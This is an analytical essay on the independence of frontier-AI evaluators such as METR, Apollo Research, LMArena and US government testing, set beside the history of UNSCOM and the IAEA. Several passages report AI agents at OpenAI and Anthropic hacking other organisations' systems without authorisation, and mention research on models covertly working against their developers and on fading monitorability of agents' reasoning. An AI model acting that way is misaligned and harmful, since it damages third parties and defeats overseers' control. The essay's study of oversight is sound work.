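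Anthropic's conditions for evaluators of frontier models are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. METR comes close to meeting all four. Accenture, which Anthropic pays and does other business with, does not seem to meet the independence condition, and Anthropic's approval rights over SecureBio conflict with freedom to publish. Anthropic says its arrangements with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, and it may expand SecureBio's rights after its current review.

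Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic picked METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

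Two of the three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and says that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

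OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors.

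OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to explain. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess", according to the text in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Whichever account is true, a clear rule would give staff less reason to withhold information from evaluators.

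### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors access, depending on each one's needs, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and "checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

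| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months; contact with authorised employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
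| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a developer without a veto over a report can still limit it by controlling the evidence. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, as Mowshowitz reports.

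OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage the employee with the most to reveal, especially so soon after the dismissals, and it falls short of the candid one-on-one conversations that the open letter asks for.

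In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access is very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, weeks after Altman's promise.

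OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models most relevant to the safety claims they examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as credible work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. But even if the assessors get that access, OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised on the published terms, because they cannot read employees' messages or ask unplanned questions, as an employee ordinarily can.

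Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a rival developer would care about most. METR may learn a great deal about misbehaviour in the one training run it has permission to study, but it would not learn whether OpenAI had broken an agreement not to start another run.

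## What followed when evaluators of AI were accused of bias?

### LMArena and the large developers

An evaluator can be accused of favouritism even if it never sees confidential documents, as LMArena was. The site ranks chatbots using votes from visitors, who enter a prompt and pick the answer they prefer from two unidentified models. It grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and had more than a million visitors a month by spring 2025, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*.

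In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) charged LMArena with favouring a few large companies. Its authors came from the Canadian developer Cohere, from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and from several other institutions. They analysed more than 2.8 million comparisons over five months and reported three main advantages:

- Companies could test several unreleased models at once without having to publish them all. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 if the leaderboard for vision is included. Google tested 10.
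- Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data (an estimated 19.2% and 20.4%). A combined 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%.
- LMArena put proprietary models in front of voters more often and removed fewer of them from the site.

Voting data is valuable because a developer can use it to tune models to voters' tastes, which may raise the models' rank without making them better at anything else. Private testing can also raise a model's rank through luck. If a developer submits 27 equally good variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the variants' true level on average. With four variants, it would be about 10 points above.

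LMArena denied treating anyone unfairly. It said it had tried to honour every evaluation request, and that a company that chooses to submit more models does not wrong one that submits fewer. It also said the paper contained factual errors, and that companies can't pick their best score because the public leaderboard shows only the score of the model they release.

This last point would answer the objection about luck if LMArena scored released models on new votes, because a lucky variant would fall back to its true level. It doesn't answer the objection about tuning, because a company that tries 27 genuinely different versions will probably find one that voters really do prefer. Equal treatment also requires every developer to know what it may ask for. LMArena said its policy on pre-release testing had long been public, but the paper claims that LMArena told only some developers they could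 run several tests at once, according to BetaKit.

Cohere had a stake in the accusation, since its Command A model ranked 19th. It had also submitted private variants for the first time during the period, four in all. But Cohere's motives matter little, because the case rests mainly on counts of models and votes, which LMArena could compare with its own records.

The paper called for a cap on private variants, a ban on withdrawing scores, fairer sampling and more openness about which models LMArena removes. BetaKit reports only one rule change, which came before the paper. Meta had uploaded a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters, but released a different version. LMArena said this was not what it expected of developers and updated its policy. Neither BetaKit nor Live Science reported that any developer had left the leaderboard in protest, which would have meant giving up publicity to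 rivals. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research division, said the authors wanted "changes to the arena".

### METR's investigation and Amodei's essay

The dispute over METR involved much more sensitive work. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, METR urged AI companies to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR was promoting the kind of work it was about to do. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, came out on 26 August.

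The hacking went on for two months, but OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, which covered the whole two months in less depth. The restriction limited what METR could find, but there was no dispute about what had happened, because OpenAI's report described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

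On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. He named METR as an example and said Anthropic would admit such evaluators without waiting for the others. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei considered admitting them the key step towards making any agreement to slow down verifiable. That week, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

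METR might now be vouching for one company to its rivals and to the government, and its critics became much louder.

### The accusations against METR

Two days after the essay appeared, the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) posted an "audit" of Anthropic's finances on X and called for a Congressional investigation. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic shares worth over $7.7 billion into a foundation that funds METR's wider network. He claimed that many of METR's backers would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming it. He also said that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for evaluators. The post had drawn nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it.

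The *New York Post* focused on personal ties and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated the Post's findings in a more hostile tone. According to AFP, critics including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks still sits on President Trump's technology advisory council.

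The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) objected for nearly the opposite reason in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR would make oversight too weak. SE Gyges argued that auditing rules would disqualify an accountant with comparable social ties to a client. SE Gyges also pointed out that METR has only about 35 employees to check a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Only the objection about social ties concerns bias, since an evaluator with no ties could still be too small, or have too little authority, to find a violation.

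### Which ties are documented?

The claim that attracted the most attention is partly documented. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. Bass's figure matches that upper limit, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The latest available tax filing for their Good Ventures Foundation groups private investments together and doesn't list Anthropic by name, so it doesn't show how much the foundation depends on the shares.

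Other ties are easier to establish, but they show less than METR's critics infer from them.

| Documented tie | Reported by | What critics infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic, once funded the organisation METR grew out of. It also funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. | SE Gyges | Coefficient intended the RAND money for METR, which still depends on Anthropic's investors. |
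| Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. | SE Gyges | Anthropic and METR's backers share the same interests. |
| The organisation METR grew out of was the Alignment Research Center. Its leader, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Dario Amodei. | The Blaze | METR was never at a distance from Anthropic. |
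| METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student. | The Blaze | Shared beliefs slant METR's findings. |

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported two more ties. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing rules out the possibility that a board seat influenced the investigation, but it does not rule out influence from the prospect of one. No public evidence shows whether anyone was discussing a seat at the time.

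METR also said it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses Bass's statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is false if taken literally, but not the subtler claim that METR's donors hold Anthropic shares. That claim would undermine METR's findings only if the donors supplied a large part of its income and METR's staff expected to lose the money for criticising Anthropic. SE Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, and admits that the suspicion about the RAND grant cannot be proved. Nobody has produced evidence that a donor threatened METR or that METR feared one would.

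The accusations also imply opposite biases. METR has reason to play down the dangers of Anthropic's models if it wants to protect Anthropic's share price, but to exaggerate them if its staff are committed to the view that AI is extremely dangerous or want more work for evaluators. Bass makes both claims, and together they can explain any finding METR might publish. In the earlier example, a clean report lost more of its value when A suspected bias but did not know its direction. A critic who wants people to discount METR's reports should say which ones.

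METR also has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. That may make it more acceptable to those companies than to the public, because neither company has an obvious reason to think METR favours the other, but leniency towards both would still harm everyone else.

### Bak-Coleman's version of the charge

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, made a similar charge in November without the political hostility. The paper covers the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the AEF-1 standard, which has twelve members, including METR. Bak-Coleman traces a recurring pattern where billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to judge BP and Shell if the oil companies' investors had funded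 it through a charity.

Bak-Coleman uses METR's own conflict-of-interest test against it. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks one would, for much of the field, whatever any individual intends. This argument is about independence in appearance. But METR's test concerns conflicts of the staff working on a particular assessment. If a map of the whole field shows that some other member of the Forum once took money from a particular charity, that does not show that an assessment of OpenAI was biased. Bak-Coleman also used AI extensively to build the map and invites corrections.

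The map does point to a problem that the other critics missed. Evaluators with common donors and advisers give less protection to those who rely on them than the same number of unconnected evaluators would. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI later chose both organisations as assessors.

### The White House accord

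Curi reported in mid-September that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models instead, and a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. Consultancies such as Booz Allen were also candidates to replace the evaluators.

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* ("super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI). The one-page agreement has four layers, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains:

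1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

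Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and several other technology companies attended the meeting but didn't sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The White House could have used the accord to exclude METR or name a replacement, but did not. Each company may choose an evaluator its rivals distrust, and the accord gives those rivals no way to object.

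On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies with four weeks to find an auditor will probably turn to organisations that already know their systems, so the deadline may help the evaluators whose closeness to the industry worried officials in September.

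### What did the accusations change?

METR kept its main partners. Anthropic was still negotiating with it on 18 September, after the accusations had spread, and by mid-October had given METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI hired METR again in November, though for a narrower project than METR had proposed. METR had also run pilot projects with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon before the controversy. It is not yet public whether Google DeepMind and Meta will choose METR as their auditor under the accord, or whether Amazon will do so without one.

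Anthropic also added Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, and OpenAI added Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The timing gives little reason to think the charge of bias prompted these additions. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership only four days after Bass's post, and two companies are unlikely to have planned such a large investment that quickly. Both developers had other good reasons to add evaluators. METR is small and doesn't specialise in biology, and more than 100 researchers had called for each company to admit several organisations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also warned against leaving oversight to a handful of bodies.

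The accusers generally criticised METR's ties and did not dispute its findings. Protos, summarising Bass's charge, referred to METR's "curiously positive safety reviews" but gave no example and said it had not checked the claims. SE Gyges even praised METR's professionalism and candour. The Hugging Face report was an obvious one to challenge for anyone who thought METR too friendly to developers, and OpenAI had already confirmed its central facts.

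METR's later review of Anthropic is less conclusive. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR had questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator could have reached that verdict, but so could a mildly biased one that criticised the method and avoided challenging the conclusion. Another team would have to repeat the assessment to determine which kind of evaluator METR was.

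The accusations probably did more to change what evaluators had to explain. Before September, few people outside the field had any reason to ask who funded METR. Afterwards, journalists and officials treated its donors and its staff's marriages and former employers as relevant. That hurts evaluators even when the companies stay, because their reports are supposed to persuade people who did not see the evaluations.

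### The lawsuit over the government's secret tests

A public evaluator doesn't need fees from developers or money from wealthy donors, and a developer can't dismiss it. But it answers to politicians, who have their own interests.

In June 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model, and "trusted partners" would then get it before the public. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Anthropic, which had to suspend worldwide access to two models within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but refused to describe it. The official said it was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to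 broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the criteria for granting access to models, but not the classified benchmarks. It alleges that outsiders cannot tell whether the government decides on public-interest grounds or out of favouritism.

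Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) gives more pointed reasons for distrust. It accuses the administration of using regulation to play companies off against each other, and of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. These accusations are about the government's past conduct. They don't show that it has manipulated a model review, and the secrecy makes it hard to establish whether it has.

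Protect Democracy's complaint cites METR as an example of what the government should be doing. It describes how METR and Redwood used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the coordination of roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and published the results within about six weeks. Less than two weeks after Protect Democracy filed the complaint, Bass told millions of readers that nobody could trust METR. Protect Democracy judged METR by its published work, while Bass judged it by its funding, and an outsider could reasonably consider both.

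More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan.

The government declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had struck with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of what they contain:

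- a seven-page framework dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government identifies as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The government replied that disclosure could gravely damage national security and expose confidential business information. There is a case for keeping some of this secret, because the names of trusted partners came from companies' customer lists and detailed tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. The case for keeping the framework itself secret is weaker, because the government had already shared it with selected companies. The government also claimed an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August unless the document was classified later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling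 on the exemptions by early November.

The government's main testing body has also become less open. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed for "super intelligence", has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who say the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring more influence and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

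If the centre publishes nothing about a released model, the public can't tell whether the model passed its tests, failed and was released anyway, or was never tested. Even an honest evaluator then gives outsiders no assurance. Developers know more than the public and have more to fear from the government, and they seem to have kept cooperating. The withheld messages to labs run until 17 September, more than two weeks after Protect Democracy sued.

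### Who accused, and who could leave?

| Evaluator | Main accusers | What they stood to gain | What happened to cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Researchers led from Cohere | Rules that might improve Cohere's rank | No reported withdrawals |
| METR | Commentators, the *New York Post*, Sacks and Bak-Coleman | Readers for some; for opponents of AI regulation, a weaker source of evidence in its favour | Anthropic and OpenAI kept METR and added other evaluators |
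| US government | Protect Democracy, with a wider coalition calling for openness | The documents, publicity and influence over policy | Developers continued to take part; the public still cannot see the rules |

Cohere had the clearest commercial motive and also the most measurable evidence. Bak-Coleman and Protect Democracy had no competing product, but neither could show that an evaluator had reached a false conclusion. An outsider who ranked these accusations by the accusers' motives would therefore put them in nearly the wrong order.

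Cooperation survived in all three cases partly because the people who doubted the evaluator could not end it. Bass could not cancel METR's access to Anthropic, and Protect Democracy could not stop a developer from submitting a model to the government. Cohere could have left LMArena, but would have hurt itself by leaving. Developer A, by contrast, could end the agreement by starting its own training run as soon as it stopped believing the auditor.

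Among the signatories of the White House accord, Musk came closest to A's position. His company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and his proposal that labs review each other would have made rivals less dependent on METR. Two weeks later he signed the accord, which lets each of those rivals choose its own auditor. But the accord doesn't require xAI to hold back a model if the auditors report that the other labs are holding theirs back, so Musk risked very little by trusting the auditors.

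## What have states done when they judged inspectors biased?

METR's critics could not end its work, but governments have more power over the bodies that check them. They can shut inspectors out, veto a mandate, reject a finding or block the appointment of new staff. Iraq, Iran, Russia and the United States have used such powers after accusing a verifier of bias.

### Iraq and UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Economic sanctions would continue until the inspectors confirmed that Iraq had disarmed.

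Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. It expelled the commission's American inspectors in November 1997 and two months later blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer. Because Iraq had lied to the inspectors for years, denying until 1995 that it had ever run an offensive biological weapons programme, an outsider could reasonably have seen the accusation as an excuse.

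In early 1999, American newspapers reported that much of what Iraq had alleged about spying by inspectors was true. According to the *Washington Post*, US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had also been running its own eavesdropping operation since 1996, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The units it suspected of hiding them also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone planning to attack him. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States had wanted inspectors to gather information about Saddam's movements.

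The spying did not make UNSCOM's findings false. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and exposed the biological programme. They also reported correctly that Iraq had not accounted for all its weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its remaining chemical stockpile in 1991, rather than keeping it as many governments had assumed. Iraq could not convincingly prove this afterwards.

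Iraq's complaint therefore concerns a different kind of bias from the false accusation that developer B feared. An inspector who reports accurately can still harm the inspected party by passing what they learn to an enemy, and complying with the agreement doesn't protect against that.

In August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections, and on 31 October it ended all cooperation. It backed down two weeks later under threat of air strikes. In December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing its work and withdrew its staff. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned. The targets included the security units on which UNSCOM had eavesdropped.

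For almost four years, no UN inspector looked for chemical or biological weapons in Iraq. The IAEA made brief yearly visits from 2000, but only to check nuclear material that Iraq had declared. For anything else, governments had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

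### How UNMOVIC differed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, led it from 2000.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Mostly experts on loan from governments, which went on paying them | UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government |
| Money | Staff and equipment from governments, plus Iraqi funds under UN control | 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales that the UN supervised |
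| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments | Accepted from governments, with nothing given in return |

Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC, but the UN controlled the account, so Iraq could not use the money to reward or punish the inspectors. The central pool in the Gujarat experiment worked similarly.

These changes addressed most of Iraq's complaint, but Iraq still refused to admit UNMOVIC until the United States threatened to invade. The inspectors arrived in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded later that month.

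RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defence institute, gives several reasons why Washington dismissed such findings, including the IAEA's failure to discover the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s and political interests in favour of an invasion. Reform had made the inspectors more independent of Washington, but it did not reduce Washington's suspicion of Iraq. In the earlier table, a party that starts with a 50% estimate of cheating can't cooperate unless it trusts the verifier completely, and American officials thought cheating was far more likely than that.

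### Iran's charges against the IAEA

The IAEA is an institutional inspectorate, a standing body with its own staff that inspects on behalf of all parties. It checks that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Its secretariat, under Director General Rafael Grossi, carries out the inspections and writes reports. A Board of Governors from 35 member states decides how to respond to those reports.

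On 31 May 2025, the secretariat reported that Iran had given no credible explanation for uranium found at undeclared sites. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the report "absolutely biased". According to Dawn, he said that Western governments had used it to obtain the Board's resolution and that the resolution gave Israel a pretext for war. Iranian state media had already released documents that they said proved collusion between Grossi and Israel (Iran International, *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion*, 2025).

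Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, also charged that the first site struck was a fuel plate plant whose location only the IAEA knew, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). Iran accuses Grossi of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, a complaint its Vienna mission repeated in Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026).

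The IAEA also has a complaint against Iran. *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iranian authorities had collected and studied its confidential documents some years earlier. Such documents can show an inspected party what inspectors suspect, so that it can prepare its answers.

### How well do Iran's charges hold up?

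The Jerusalem Post found that the released documents were public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, routine correspondence with an Israeli diplomat, and that diplomat's own emails. An Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source on this, but Iran chose which documents to publish and presumably started with the most damaging.

Eslami's claim about the fuel plate plant is the closest parallel to the UNSCOM affair and the hardest to check. IAEA reports had listed such a plant at Isfahan for years, so its existence was public, although its exact building may have been secret. Nothing comparable to the 1999 UNSCOM disclosures has emerged, but this is only mildly reassuring because those disclosures came out after the inspections had ended.

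RUSI's commentary distinguishes the secretariat's report from the Board's vote. The Board is political, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, so Iran has some grounds for calling it politicised. But the report repeated concerns that the agency had raised under several directors general. It also stated that the IAEA had no credible indication of a current, undeclared weapons programme, which a report meant to justify an attack would be unlikely to include. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. RUSI's commentator had previously criticised Grossi for being too outspoken on some questions, so this defence of the agency carries more weight than one from someone who usually supports it.

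An accurate report can still give a government an excuse for war. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* explains that "non-compliance" with nuclear safeguards has no agreed definition, so people may mistake a finding of it for proof of a secret weapons programme. Iran had failed to answer questions and give access, but the Board had not found that it was building a bomb.

The charge that Grossi refuses to condemn the attacks is misleading. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that on the first day of the war he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions that call such attacks violations of the UN Charter. He may be reluctant to blame particular governments, but he has treated Russia the same way. RUSI notes that his refusal to blame Russia directly for violating basic safety principles at the Zaporizhzhia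 nuclear plant has exasperated Ukraine.

Grossi has a conflict of interest that Iran could point to, because he is a candidate for UN secretary-general and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto him. According to El Litoral's *Irán amenazó al argentino que aspira a dirigir la ONU*, he received eight votes for and six against in an informal poll on 20 November 2026, and three of the votes against came from permanent members. But his candidacy gives him a reason to be careful, not a clear reason to be hard on Iran, because he needs China and Russia, which oppose the resolutions against Iran, as much as the United States, Britain and France, which sponsor them. The day after the poll, an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called Grossi an Israeli and said he would get what he deserved.

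### The suspension and three attempts to restore access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing of Iran began, and by the end of June 2025 it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, the law banned new cameras, access for inspectors and reporting to the agency.

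Iran never applied the law fully. Its Supreme National Security Council could approve requests case by case, and inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August. Rauf, who used to head the IAEA's work on verification policy, explains in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that Russia had insisted on the inspection because of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. Russia had something Iran wanted and got inspectors into Bushehr, but Western governments could not get them into the bombed sites.

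Grossi and Iran's foreign minister first tried to arrange a wider return of inspectors on 9 September 2025, when they signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. But as Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) pointed out, the agreement had no timetable, and UN sanctions were about to return. The sanctions returned at the end of the month. Inspectors still got into each undamaged facility at least once by February 2026, except a power plant under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but they did not get into the bombed ones.

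On 20 November 2025, the IAEA Board passed a resolution demanding Iran's full cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that nineteen members voted for it, three against, and twelve abstained. Iran declared the ten-week-old Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

The second attempt was part of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, where Grossi advised on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped inspecting again.

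In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. Grossi said it required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later by resuming its attacks.

Iran's formal reason for refusing access is now the war, and bias is a secondary complaint. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access impossible, and that the law of treaties excuses a state from obligations it cannot perform. He added that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first, and also accused its secretariat of "politically influenced reporting".

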